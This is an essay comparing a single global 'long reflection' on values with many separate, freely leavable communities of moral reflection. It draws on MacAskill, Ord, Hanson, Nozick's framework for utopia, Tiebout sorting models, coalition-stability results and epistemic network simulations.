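# Separate communities of moral reflection with a right to leave, as an alternative to one global reflection

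## One shared reflection or many separate ones

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before it takes irreversible steps such as settling the galaxy. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord popularized the idea between 2018 and 2020, and most accounts describe a single process for the whole species. In the alternative, parallel reflection, many communities deliberate about values separately, each under its own rules, and any member who dislikes the rules may leave. The choice between the two depends largely on how much power each would require someone to hold. A process that must last for centuries despite opposition from anyone who would rather act sooner appears to need a guardian, an actor strong enough to protect the process against everyone and therefore able to abuse its power. Supporters of separate communities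 hope to need no guardian, or at least a much weaker one.

### The long reflection and viatopia

In interviews from 2018, which MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill pointed out that Aristotle defended slavery even though he was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics. MacAskill reasoned that people today are probably wrong about something just as serious, and that a species that spread to the stars too early would take its moral errors with it. He therefore wanted humanity to reduce the risk of extinction to nearly zero and then spend a very long time studying what is of value. He imagined some ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. This would be a short delay in a future of billions of years, and he compared it to the few minutes anyone should spend thinking before choosing a career.

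In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflect, and then act on what it has found. According to passages quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), the aim is a final answer to which future would be best. If moral questions have true answers, humanity should look for the true one. If they don't, it should look for the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection, or, if they would still disagree, for the best conciliation between the remaining views. In an endnote, Ord considers deals in which the holders of rival views divide the galaxies among themselves, so his plan could end in many separate societies, but only after a common inquiry had failed to bring people together. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists proposed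 lengths for the period that range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to millions of years.

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill proposes a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. It is an intermediate state in which society is on course for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one proposal for viatopia, and there could be others. He contrasts viatopia with utopian planning, because past utopias tend to look dystopian to later readers. He also contrasts it with solving urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks is too weak a guide when superintelligent AI would raise many huge problems at once. His provisional list of what a viatopia might contain includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over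 time.

MacAskill's list also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible. The danger is lock-in, when nobody can any longer change a set of values or rulers, in one community or everywhere. Nothing on the list settles whether people should deliberate together or apart. He asks for enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements, but he doesn't specify who would provide it.

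### What it would take to guard a single process

Felix Stocker, an early critic, doubted that humanity could reach a long reflection or sustain it. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), he observed that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or a hegemon with a monopoly on nuclear power. Yet people would want to reflect on whether to live under such a power before accepting it. Defection is another problem. If the first group to explore the galaxy gains an enormous prize, a selfish group will compare that prize with its share in a completed reflection, discounted by the chance that another group defects. As that chance rises, waiting becomes worth less and more groups prefer to go, which raises the chance further. Stocker thought that only authoritarian political institutions could stop this process.

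A long reflection would need a very reliable guard against any group breaking out. If the chance of a breakout is 1 per cent in each century, independently of the other centuries, a reflection of 10,000 years reaches its end with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 5 per cent a century, the probability falls to 0.6 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the risk must stay near 0.1 per cent a century. Nobody knows the true rates, but a treaty with inspectors is unlikely to keep the risk that low, which is why critics have something much stronger in mind.

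The economist Robin Hanson thinks that even a ban on a few dramatic acts would not be enough to prevent irreversible change. He argued in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that such change seldom comes from one decision that somebody could veto. Many small local choices run in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes so broad and deep that they are extremely hard to reverse. (The spread of the car would be an example, though it is not his.) Preventing change of that kind for centuries would require far closer supervision of ordinary life than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics does. Coordination on that scale, Hanson wrote, "really would deserve the name 'world government'". He also warned that people who grow used to a static world of value discussion may come to think it ideal. If ending the regime takes a strong consensus, a small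 group could then block the end forever, and the long reflection would itself become a case of lock-in.

Hanson quotes passages in which Ord had already answered part of this objection. Ord wrote that a politically homogenised world with a single point of control could raise existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values, and he guessed that the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints would serve better. He also wanted humanity to be confident in its broad aims before each bold and potentially irreversible action, which is much less than a freeze on everything. On this reading, the long reflection resembles a short list of forbidden acts. Hanson concedes that slowing change in a few limited areas for limited times might be possible.

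How well the reply works depends on how many changes the list forbids. If it covers only changes that nobody could ever reverse, it forbids almost nothing, because with enough effort people could undo almost anything except extinction. If it also covers changes that are merely very hard to reverse, it has to include Hanson's small cumulative changes, along with the supervision they would call for. Any version would presumably forbid settling other stars, which is the prohibition somebody would gain most from breaking. Ord's answer therefore reduces the guardian's job but doesn't eliminate it.

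Stocker thought that the best answer for defenders was to make the reflection short. He took all human thought to date to be on the order of 10^36 operations, and noted that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 in a second. If the right AI system could find the answers in a few days, defectors would have little time to act. But he was not persuaded, because the same dangers would exist while people built the machine, and because it is not clear that more computation would solve philosophical problems.

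Goldstein and Salib (2026) extend the complaint about coercion to viatopia, writing in *Liberalism Forever* that both proposals "sound liberal in the abstract but risk illiberalism when implemented". They would govern the far future with suitably adapted markets and democracy. The civilisation they sketch differs from one shared reflection because some planets govern themselves with little outside input. Federated levels of government sit above the planets, and the wider a level reaches, the weaker its requirements.

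### Deliberating apart

MacAskill's own account also allowed for variety. Larks (2022), a forum writer who criticised the idea in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, quotes passages from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* that favour cultural diversity and fairly free migration. MacAskill suggested that when people move from one society to another, they give at least some evidence that the second is better for them. He also wanted to keep any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly through international rules limiting how populous a country may become. Whoever enforced such a cap would also be a guardian. Larks points out that the cap could stop the migration that was meant to provide the evidence.

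Under parallel reflection, communities reflect separately from the start. Imagine three communities that disagree about how to treat animals. Ord (2020) writes in *The Long Reflection* that people woke up to the injustice in this area only very recently. The first community raises livestock for food and forbids cruelty. The second forbids killing animals but keeps them for milk and wool. The third has given up every use of animals and is debating whether to relieve suffering in the wild. Each community debates the question among its own members, runs its own schools and courts, and changes its rules when its members change their minds, and no verdict binds all of humanity. The few common rules forbid communities to attack one another, or to hold or punish anyone who wants to move.

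The philosopher Robert Nozick described a world broadly like this in 1974, and later writers proposed designs such as Archipelago and Patchwork. Few writers on the long reflection have taken up the question. Aldred (2024) wanted his *Long Reflection Reading List* to include work on whether to divide the future among people with different preferences or to combine those preferences, but he found no real discussion of it.

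One reason for wanting separate communities is liberty, the principle that nobody, however wise or well-meaning, may impose values on others. On this view the third community has no right to close the first one's farms, even if its members are correct about animals. Another reason is that nobody yet knows which values are right, and several inquiries that start from different assumptions may discover more than a single inquiry would.

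MacAskill made a point similar to the second reason in 2018, when he imagined dividing the universe into ten billion shares, one for each living person, and letting the owners trade. He hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he would become more doubtful that one exists. Convergence is good evidence only when people reach a view independently, because members of a single assembly may agree just by following one another. MacAskill also saw a risk in separation, which is that many of the owners might miss the correct answer if it exists.

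The two reasons lead to different rules. If the first two communities freely decide to copy the third, a defender of liberty has no objection, but someone who valued the three inquiries for what they might discover has lost two of them. A person who cared only about learning might even keep the communities apart by force, and would certainly want them to exchange results. The argument from learning also no longer applies once the question is settled, while the argument from liberty holds as long as people disagree. Neither gives a satisfactory answer about the animals, who cannot move to the third community and whose killing across the border its members must tolerate.

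### Enforcement, exit and growth

Suppose militants from the third community raid the farms of the first. If every community can defend itself easily, the common rules may hold without a guardian over the communities. If not, somebody must punish the raid, and an actor who can punish any community may be able to rule them all. So the first question is whether parallel reflection can do without a powerful guardian. The guardian's task would be lighter than the one Hanson described, because nobody has to prevent change inside the communities, but it would have no planned end. MacAskill was unsure whether anyone could enforce his ten billion shares into the future, although he thought some arguments favoured it. Dividing the guardian's power is one way to limit the danger. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he discusses why a coalition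 of democracies that built superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. The evidence on enforcement consists mostly of institutional designs, along with proposals for decoupling, which means keeping the outcome of deliberation independent of the competition for power and resources.

A fifteen-year-old girl in the first community might come to believe that slaughter is murder. The common rules give her a right of exit, an enforceable claim to leave without anyone stopping or punishing her. But she may have no money, no relatives elsewhere and little idea of how the other communities live. What would enable her to use that right, and what would protect her if she stayed? The same questions arise for dissenters, for women in some communities, and for anyone else the local rules put at a disadvantage. Philosophers have argued about such people for decades, and judges have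 decided real cases. Mathematical models of sorting address the narrower question of whether people who can move end up where they are better off.

Unequal growth could undo the arrangement even if no community attacks another or stops its members from leaving. If the three communities begin at equal size and the first doubles every generation while the others stay level, after ten generations it is 1,024 times as large as either of them. If children also keep their parents' values, 99.8 per cent of people then hold its view of animals, without anyone having been persuaded of it. On a crowded planet, lack of room would eventually slow the first community's growth, but a community that expands into space could keep growing for much longer. Finding out whether fast-growing communities would displace slow ones would take models of growth and selection, and evidence from communities with very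 different birth rates.

These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A thought experiment can make an arrangement clear and attractive without giving any reason to think it would last. A model's results hold only under its assumptions. Laboratory experiments can test whether separated groups find more than one large group does, but over short periods and on problems with known answers, which moral questions may not have. Religious settlements and other existing communities have lasted for decades or centuries, but most have been inside states with police and courts, so they provide little evidence about life without a guardian. Nobody has run a system of separate, freely leavable communities of moral reflection across a planet, let alone across many star systems.

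## Nozick's thought experiment of worlds that people may leave

Nozick set out his version of separate communities in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The rest of the book defends the minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Nozick wanted the last chapter to stand on its own, so that readers who rejected his theory of individual rights might still accept it. The chapter begins with a thought experiment in which people can leave any society without difficulty or loss, and nobody has to protect them as they leave. Most of the difficulties appear when he applies the thought experiment to the real world.

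### Imagining worlds and leaving them

Suppose you can create a world by imagining it and the people who live in it. Everyone you imagine can create worlds in the same way. They may stay in your world or leave for worlds of their own, whose inhabitants can leave in turn. If some of them leave, your world continues without them, and you may abandon it too.

Nozick wondered whether this coming and going would ever stop. He called a world stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last if everyone in it could leave. You might prefer a world in which everyone waits on you, but its other inhabitants would soon leave, so it gives you no reason to leave your own. Nozick didn't prove that any stable world exists. He used "association" for a world that everyone is fully free to leave and "east-berlin" for a world that forbids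 some of its inhabitants to leave.

The definition doesn't require the inhabitants to agree about what makes a society good. They judge by their own standards, which differ, so different people will settle in different worlds. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that stability also depends on what people want at the time. If their values change, they may come to prefer another world to one that used to suit them all. This will probably happen often in communities of moral reflection, since they exist partly to change their members' minds.

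You might imagine a world of slaves who want nothing more than to serve you and so would never leave. To prevent this, Nozick added the condition that you may not imagine people in a way that you know will guarantee, by logic or by psychology, that they want the life you planned for them.

### How exit limits exploitation

Suppose you imagine a world in which you are an absolute monarch and exploit everyone else. Your subjects would all be better off in the same world without you, so they leave together and create it. The same reasoning applies to any group of exploiters, so Nozick concludes that an association is stable only if no group of members could secede and make all of themselves better off. He notes that economists have a closely related concept, the core, which is the set of divisions of goods that no group can improve on by withdrawing with what it owns.

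He then considered your subjects' choice. When they decide whether to stay with you, they face the same question as a community deciding whether to admit you. They will accept you only if they gain at least as much from your presence as they give up to you. If one association offers you less than it would gain, another can offer a little more and still come out ahead. The associations can't collude to keep their offers low, because you can always imagine more bidders. The offers therefore rise until you receive your marginal contribution, the amount that your presence adds to the others.

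Suppose a weaver's work is worth 10 units a year to the other members of her community, and they give her 4 in return. For simplicity, suppose also that whatever a community gives her is worth as much to her as what its members give up to provide it. A rival community where she would be equally useful can offer her 5 and still gain, another can offer 6, and competition pushes the offers up towards 10. If she can move without any loss, her own community must give her about 10 to keep her.

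Now suppose that leaving costs her the equivalent of 3 a year, with the expense of the move spread over the years she expects to live in her new home. An offer of 10 is then worth only 7 to her. Her community has to raise what she receives from 4 to 7 to keep her, but it has no reason to go further and can still withhold about 3.

Nozick considered only free exit, but a cost of leaving is simple to add. Let *v* be what a member adds to the others each year, *w* what she receives from them, and *c* the yearly cost of leaving. If rivals will pay up to *v*, she stays only when *w* ≥ *v* − *c*, or equivalently *v* − *w* ≤ *c*. The difference *v* − *w* measures how much the community exploits her, so exploitation cannot exceed the cost of leaving.

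The limit applies to each member separately, so a ruler with a thousand subjects like the weaver could still take 3,000 a year. It also depends on how much competition there is. If her skills are worth only 8 to the best available rival, her community can withhold 5, which is the 3 that leaving costs plus the 2 by which the rival's offer falls short. The community may also be able to raise the cost of leaving, for example by confiscating the property of anyone who goes. If that would cost her another 4 a year, the community can withhold 9. Competition doesn't protect her if she has never heard of the rival.

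Even easy exit doesn't help people who add little to the others. No community will bid for a man who is too ill to work. Nozick answered that members may give away part of what they receive, and that a community may divide its product in another way, such as equally, if all its members agree. But suppose ten people share equally, and nine of them add 10 each while the tenth adds 1. Everyone receives 9.1, so each of the nine gives up 0.9. If the losses from moving are smaller than that, any of the nine who doesn't believe in sharing will leave, and each departure reduces the share of those who remain. If the losses are 3, they will all stay. Easy exit makes it harder to exploit people, but it also makes it harder to support the weak unless the strong are willing.

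### From imagined worlds to real communities

Nozick's real-world counterpart to the imagined worlds is a wide range of communities that people can join if the members admit them, shape as they like, and leave. He called this arrangement the framework, and also meta-utopia, because people can attempt many different utopias within it. He conceded that the framework differs from the imagined worlds in several ways, each of which weakens the protection that people get from being able to leave.

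Real people cannot create the neighbours they want. The weaver may want a community of pacifist artisans and find only six others who agree with her. If too few people share her tastes or value what she can do, no other community bids for her, and her own can keep more of what she contributes. Nozick replied that a range of communities still lets more people come close to the life they want than a single kind of community would. This is a reasonable answer if the alternative is one pattern for everyone, but it doesn't restore the competition that limits exploitation.

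Real communities also have borders to defend and disputes to settle, and one may raid another, whereas in the thought experiment an association can affect another only by attracting its members. Finding out about other communities and travelling to them also takes resources, which adds directly to *c*. Finally, Nozick accepted that some communities may keep members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them leaving, so somebody would have to enforce freedom of movement against communities that wish to restrict it.

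Nozick admitted that an arrangement that meets most of the conditions of an ideal may be worse than one that departs further from it. The example of the ten members suggests how: if travel becomes cheaper for the nine alone, so that they can afford to leave and the tenth cannot, he is worse off than if nobody could move. Nozick claimed only to have made a case for the framework, not to have established it.

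Life inside the communities could be strict. Nozick expected some of them to ban books, regulate sex or pool all income, even though a minimal state may not do these things to its citizens. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia*, a short introduction to the chapter, gives the Amish refusal of electricity as an example and says there is no ground for forbidding such a community as long as it holds nobody captive. Nozick thought that a commune could make a member choose between giving up her earnings and leaving, even if almost everyone wanted to live in communes and she had no other kind of community to join. He argued that the others would not be violating her rights, because she has no right to their help in living differently. His right of exit is therefore much weaker than effective exit, which requires somewhere to go.

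Nozick was more troubled by communities that change. It is easy to tell people who dislike the rules not to join, but much harder to tell someone to leave a place where she has spent most of her life and made her friends. He proposed that a person joining a community could require it, by contract, to compensate her if it later moved away from an agreed structure, and she could use the money to leave. Communities that revise their values as they reflect would often have to pay this compensation, which might discourage them from changing their minds. People who grew up in the community would have had no chance to negotiate such a contract, because they never chose to join.

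Leaving can also conflict with what a person owes others. Nozick mentioned someone whose community paid for his education on the understanding that he would use his skills at home, someone with a family to support, and someone the community wants to punish for a crime he committed. He gave no rule for these cases, saying only that the principles would be complicated. He also held that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. An adult could therefore permanently give up the right to leave, and if everyone did so, the framework would stop working until the next generation came of age.

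Nozick thought children posed an even harder problem. He wrote that somebody must ensure they learn about the range of alternatives, but their community may think it important that they never hear of a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. He did not pursue the problem, although it is fundamental to his scheme. The thought experiment works only because nobody may create people who are certain to want the life prepared for them, and raising a child in ignorance of every other life comes close to doing that. A real framework would need a substitute for this ban, such as compulsory lessons about other communities, which some authority would have to impose on unwilling parents.

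### Filtering and designing

Nozick wanted many communities mainly because people differ. He listed some forty people, from Moses and Socrates to Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubted that one kind of life could be best for all of them. He also argued that even if a single society would be best for everyone, people would still have to find out what it is like. He distinguished two ways of trying to do this.

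With a design device, people work out what the best society would be and build it, whereas with a filter device they start from many candidates and eliminate the bad ones. Under the framework, any group may propose a community and recruit members. People try living in it, then stay, change what they dislike, or leave. Some communities fail, some split, and others attract members and are copied elsewhere. Somebody still has to design each community, but no designer decides what everyone will end up with.

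Filtering societies requires less knowledge than designing one, because it is easier to recognise a bad society after living in it than to describe a perfect one in advance. Filtering can also improve over time, because as communities get better, people stop putting up with arrangements they once accepted, and founders have better models to copy. People also keep records, so they can revive a discarded idea when conditions change, which biological evolution cannot easily do with a lost mutation.

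A single global debate can filter ideas too. Nozick acknowledged that any planning group considers several proposals and rejects most of them. However, he insisted that people must try ideas out and not merely simulate them, because a plan differs so much from the life people lead under it. Suppose a community needs thirty years to show how its children turn out. One society could complete about 33 trials in a thousand years, while a hundred communities could complete about 3,300. The advantage would be smaller if the communities copied one another's experiments, but it would probably still be large.

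The filter keeps whatever people choose to live with, which is not always morally right. A community that raises livestock could be stable in Nozick's sense, because the animals have no say in whether it survives. Difficulty in leaving also distorts the result, since a community may keep members who would rather go. As a method of moral inquiry, the framework would therefore be better at discovering what suits its members than at discovering what they owe to anyone else.

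Filtering also doesn't require a minimal state. Nozick admitted that other filters are possible. In a footnote, he conceded that forcing people to experiment, by taxing those who don't, might produce more useful experiments than leaving them free, but he preferred to leave them free to stagnate. Bader takes up this point and argues that if people are too reluctant to try new ways of living, they might find good communities sooner under a larger state that rewarded experiments.

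### Three kinds of utopian

Nozick sorted utopians, people with a vision of the ideal society, into three kinds by what they want to do about everyone else. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone to live by their vision. Missionary utopians hope everyone will adopt it, but would use only persuasion. Existential utopians want a community that follows it to exist somewhere, so that people who like it can live that way. In the community that has given up all use of animals, imperialists would close the neighbours' farms by force, missionaries would send speakers to persuade the neighbours, and existential utopians would be satisfied with living that way themselves.

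Existential utopians can fully support the framework. Missionaries can support it too, because they value a change of heart only if it is voluntary, though they won't admire the variety it permits. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. Nozick thought that almost every utopian would eventually accept the framework, since each expects good and rational people to choose the pattern he favors once they are free to. The one exception he noted was a person who would want to impose his pattern forever because he believes that it is best for everyone, that corrupt people will never choose it, and that nothing can cure their corruption.

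Hardly anyone fits the same label on every question. Someone content to argue with her neighbours about religion may want to send in troops if they start killing their children. Someone who regards killing animals as murder will see livestock farms in the same way. People will therefore support the framework much more broadly when they disagree about how to live their own lives than when they disagree about who counts as a victim.

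### From the framework to the minimal state

Nozick ended the chapter by equating the framework with the minimal state. He gave its central authority the tasks of stopping communities from invading one another, settling disputes that they can't settle peacefully, and enforcing each person's right to leave. An authority with these powers would be a guardian. Nozick called the problem of controlling it difficult and important but set it aside, saying that he had nothing special to add to the literature on federations and on checks and balances. His later work limited what the authority may demand but didn't explain how to hold it to that limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held in 2001 that a society may enforce only an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights (rights against interference).

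Bader finds three possible arguments in the chapter for identifying the framework with the minimal state, and thinks none of them succeeds. One is that the minimal state is inspiring because people can pursue their ideals within it. Bader replies that they can do the same in many larger states, and that someone who dislikes variety won't find the minimal state inspiring anyway. Nozick's best defence here is the modest claim, which Bader partly grants, that if the minimal state is already justified on other grounds, the chapter answers the complaint that it is too dull to fight for.

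Another argument is that the minimal state is the common ground of all utopias. Any larger state restricts what communities may be like, and somebody might want to live in a community it rules out. Bader accepts this but points out that it sets only an upper limit on the size of the state, since a weaker state, or none, might leave people just as free to live in the community they prefer. Nozick himself notes that real communities, unlike the imagined ones, can attack one another and imprison their members, so his defenders can answer that somebody has to stop them. That is a good reason for enforcement, but it doesn't show that a single authority must provide it.

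Bader also finds that the common-ground argument permits things Nozick would have hated. Its only criterion is whether people are now in the community they prefer, so a ruler could achieve stability by killing or brainwashing the discontented. The argument also conflicts with Nozick's view of contracts. Suppose a woman promises to stay in a community for ten years and changes her mind after two. Nozick's theory of rights allows the community to hold her to the promise by force, but the common-ground argument requires it to let her go because she now prefers another place.

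The obvious fix is to add the individual rights from earlier in the book, which forbid killing and brainwashing, but then the chapter offers nothing to readers who reject those rights. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016), a blog post that reconstructs the argument, considers instead counting a person's preference only if she formed it autonomously. It concedes that philosophers disagree about what makes a preference authentic. Giving an official the power to decide whose preferences count would also be alarming.

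Finally, Bader disputes the argument that the minimal state is the best means of reaching utopia. People may remain in a community they dislike because moving is expensive, because their friends won't move unless everyone does, because they are misinformed, or because they are weak-willed. A more active state might help them. In the weaver's case, if the state paid 2 of the 3 that leaving costs, her community could withhold only 1. Nozick's defenders could reply that charities or joining contracts might pay for the move instead, and that a state able to tax everyone for this purpose has more power to abuse. This reply has some weight for adults who chose their community, but much less for children, who signed no contract and may depend on the people who want to keep them. Bader seems right on this point, and a framework that took children's ability to leave seriously would probably have to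 do more than the minimal state does.

Fowler's *Stability and Utopia* (1980), published in *Ethics*, was more hostile. Fowler began by applying to Nozick's theory an old gibe about Darwin's, that what was good in it was not new and what was new was not good. Part of his complaint was that the minimal state is not neutral, because communities that reject its principles will see it as "forcing its ideals on them" (quoted in Bader). The complaint has some force, because people may choose their community under the framework but not the framework itself.

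Bader grants the point but replies that the same is true of every set of common rules, and that having no common rules would suit only anarchists. He also accuses Fowler of misreading Nozick, who would let imperialists form a community and run it on their own principles but would forbid them to conquer their neighbours. Bader counts only wishes that everyone could satisfy at the same time. All people could in principle have their wishes about their own community met, since nobody's choice of home prevents anyone else's. Wishes about other people's communities can conflict, so Bader leaves them out.

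This is probably the best reply available, and it is persuasive when a religious community wants its neighbours to pray. But Bader's test also disregards the wish of people who want the farms next door to close for the animals' sake, which makes the reply less persuasive in that case.

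## Mathematical models of sorting and of separate inquiry

Nozick left open whether people who are free to move would ever settle down, and he did not prove that many separate trials would discover more than one joint search would. Economists and philosophers of science have built models relevant to both questions. These models represent communities with a few numbers and rules, so we can work out exactly what follows from their assumptions, but some of those assumptions fit communities of moral reflection badly.

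### Do people who can move settle down?

Residents of a town share services such as police protection and parks. If the government asks how much they value these services, they have a reason to understate it, because they hope to enjoy the services while others pay the taxes. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal what they want anyway when they choose where to live. A family that moves to a suburb with good schools and high taxes shows that it values the schools more than the extra taxes it pays.

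Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, that their preferences are fixed, and that they know what every community provides and charges. They have many communities to choose from, and they live on dividends, so they don't have to follow jobs. No community's actions affect any other community. Each community also has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident. Communities below that size try to attract people, and those above it try to lose some. The more communities there are and the more they differ, the closer each person comes to living under the arrangements she wants.

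A community has a best size only if some resource is limited. In Tiebout's example, a town of 13,000 people needs 500 yards of beach, so a town with 600 yards cannot take in twice as many. Without such a limit, each person could form her own municipality and live under exactly the rules she prefers. Tiebout thought this made little sense. It would make even less sense for moral reflection, because a person alone in her community has nobody to argue with.

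Two of Tiebout's assumptions are especially doubtful here, because preferences won't stay fixed in communities of reflection and communities affect one another. He noted that a town gains if its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers if its neighbour enforces the law badly. Where such effects are large, he thought that "some form of integration may be indicated", and he mentioned state police and the FBI, so even his scheme leaves work for an authority above the communities.

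In Tiebout's model, people choose among packages of services. Members of a community of reflection probably care more about who the other members are, and if so, they may never settle. *Core in a simple coalition formation game* (Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez 2001) studies situations in which each person's satisfaction depends only on who is in her group. A division into groups is stable, or in the core, if no set of people would all rather leave their groups and form a new one together.

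Three people, A, B and C, can divide into communities in five ways. A prefers B's company to C's, B prefers C's to A's, and C prefers A's to B's. All three would rather be in a pair, with either partner, than live alone or all together. None of the five divisions is stable. If everyone lives alone, or all three live together, any two can do better by forming a pair. If A and B live together, B would rather be with C, who is alone and glad to accept. C then leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B, which restores the first pair.

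Nozick calls a world stable if its inhabitants can imagine no stable world that they would prefer. If these three have nobody else to live with, the pair AB is stable if and only if BC is not, BC is stable if and only if CA is not, and CA is stable if and only if AB is not. These conditions contradict each other, so the definition cannot be applied consistently to the three pairs.

If moving were burdensome enough, the cycle would end. Suppose each person values living with her favourite partner at 3, living with the other at 2, and living alone or all together at 0. B gains only 1 by leaving A for C. If the burden of moving outweighs that gain, she stays, and the division lasts, with C left alone. The same burden would also let a community exploit its members, as happened to the weaver. Making it easier to leave, to protect people like the weaver, may therefore make communities less durable.

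It also matters whether people leave alone or in groups. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) examines weaker kinds of stability, which consider only moves by one person at a time. Suppose that A, B and C live together and each prefers this to living alone, but any two of them would be happier if they left together. The arrangement is stable in this weaker sense because nobody gains by leaving alone. A community may thus keep all its members only because they cannot coordinate their departure.

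Sönmez and colleagues found that a stable division does exist if, among any set of people still to be placed, some group is the first choice of all its members. That group forms, nobody in it wants to leave, and the same step applies to everyone else. For instance, if everybody agrees about who the wisest people are, wants the wisest companions, and can live only in groups of ten, the ten wisest will live together, then the next ten, and so on. This arrangement would last, but the people who most needed good advice would have the least access to it. The same study found that a stable division may not exist when people care only about the size of their group, or when they value a group by adding up separate values for each companion.

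### Settling into the wrong arrangement

People may also settle too soon. Suppose that 100 people live in two communities and disagree about whether to allow meat and whether to keep a weekly day of silence. Each person gets 2 points if her community adopts the rule she wants on meat, and 1 point if it adopts the rule she wants on silence. Sixty want to allow meat and forty want to ban it, and each camp is evenly split over silence.

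At first, people are sorted by their views on silence. Each community contains thirty people who want meat and twenty who oppose it, so both allow meat by majority vote. All 100 people get the rule they want on silence and sixty get the rule they want on meat, which gives 100 + 120 = 220 points. Nobody gains by moving, because the other community has the same rule on meat and a rule on silence that they don't want.

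Now suppose that a party wins an election in the silent community with a programme that includes a ban on meat, although most residents want meat. The thirty residents who want meat leave, and the twenty opponents of meat in the other community move in. All 100 people now live under the rule on meat that they favour. Both communities are now evenly split over silence, so if they keep their old rules on it, fifty people get the rule they favour. The total is 200 + 50 = 250 points, and nobody wants to move back. A political accident has produced a better arrangement, which majority voting on each rule wouldn't have reached from the same starting point.

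Kollman, Miller and Page (1997), in *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*, found a similar pattern in computer simulations. Citizens in their model vote and move if they expect another jurisdiction to serve them better, while parties adjust their positions to win votes. Some political institutions become more unstable the more citizens differ. These institutions did relatively badly when everyone lived under one government and relatively well when there were several.

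Kollman and colleagues explained the result by comparing it with simulated annealing, a method of searching for good solutions to complicated problems. The search accepts many changes for the worse at first and fewer later, so that it doesn't end at the first tolerable solution. When very different people live together, unstable politics moves them out of a poor arrangement. As like-minded people gather, they disagree less, policy becomes steadier, and the improved arrangement lasts.

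If the same holds for communities of reflection, they might do better to begin with changeable rules than with constitutions that are hard to amend. But in the example, the improvement took the day of silence away from thirty people who had had everything they wanted. And if the move itself took more than 1 point from each person, nobody would move, the majority would vote the ban out again, and the total would return to 220.

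The finding also depends on the model's assumptions. CoMSES's *Tiebout sorting*, a version of the model in a public library of simulations, fits the original outcomes fairly well. Seagren's (2015) *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational Model* confirmed the results for a single government under varied assumptions about what voters want. But it found that the results for several governments, which are the ones that matter for parallel reflection, were sensitive to those assumptions. The model also measures success by how well policies match what citizens already want, so it can show that citizens are better sorted but not that they have better values.

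### Do separate groups find better answers?

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, considered inquirers who don't yet know which option is better. They could be doctors choosing between an old drug, which they know works half the time, and a new one. The new drug works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with some degree of confidence in the new drug. In every round, she gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update her confidence on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

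If the new drug succeeds *k* times in 1,000, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is the better drug by (0.501/0.499)^(2*k* − 1000). Any result below 500 therefore counts against it. Even though the new drug is better, about 46 per cent of batches fall below 500 by chance. After a batch with 480 successes, the odds fall by about 15 per cent, and a doctor who was 53 per cent confident in the new drug drops to 49 per cent and returns to the old one. If all the doctors do the same, nobody collects more evidence about the new drug, and the mistake becomes permanent.

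Zollman compared networks of three to ten inquirers. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results, so one unlucky batch can discourage the whole community from testing the better option. In a cycle, each inquirer sees the results of only two neighbours. After an unlucky batch, some of the inquirers who didn't see it will probably go on testing the better option, and their results eventually persuade the rest to return to it. Zollman found that networks with fewer links took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option.

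David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar conclusion in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), using a problem with a vast number of possible solutions. The value of each part of a solution depends on the other parts, so every small change to a fairly good solution may make it worse even though a much better one exists. Agents copy a more successful neighbour if they have one, and otherwise try a small change. When information spreads quickly, everyone soon copies the best early solution and the alternatives disappear, so the network does better at first but worse in the long run than one where information spreads slowly. Ways of life resemble this problem more than they resemble a choice between two drugs, because a community's schools, property rules and family law have to work together.

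For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of parameter values, using at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. They found that fewer links help only when the inquirers are few, the batches of evidence are small, and the two options are almost equally good. With ten inquirers and batches of 1,000, the cycle's advantage fell below 2 per cent when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time. The advantage was gone at 52.5 per cent, because at that rate only about one batch in twenty shows fewer than 500 successes.

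Larger communities gained little accuracy from sparser connections, even on Zollman's original problem. With 100 inquirers, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of simulations, taking 20 rounds on average, while the cycle reached it in all of them but took an average of 1,977 rounds. If a round of moral inquiry lasted a thirty-year generation, the complete network would need 600 years and the cycle more than 59,000, which is several times as long as the reflection MacAskill imagined.

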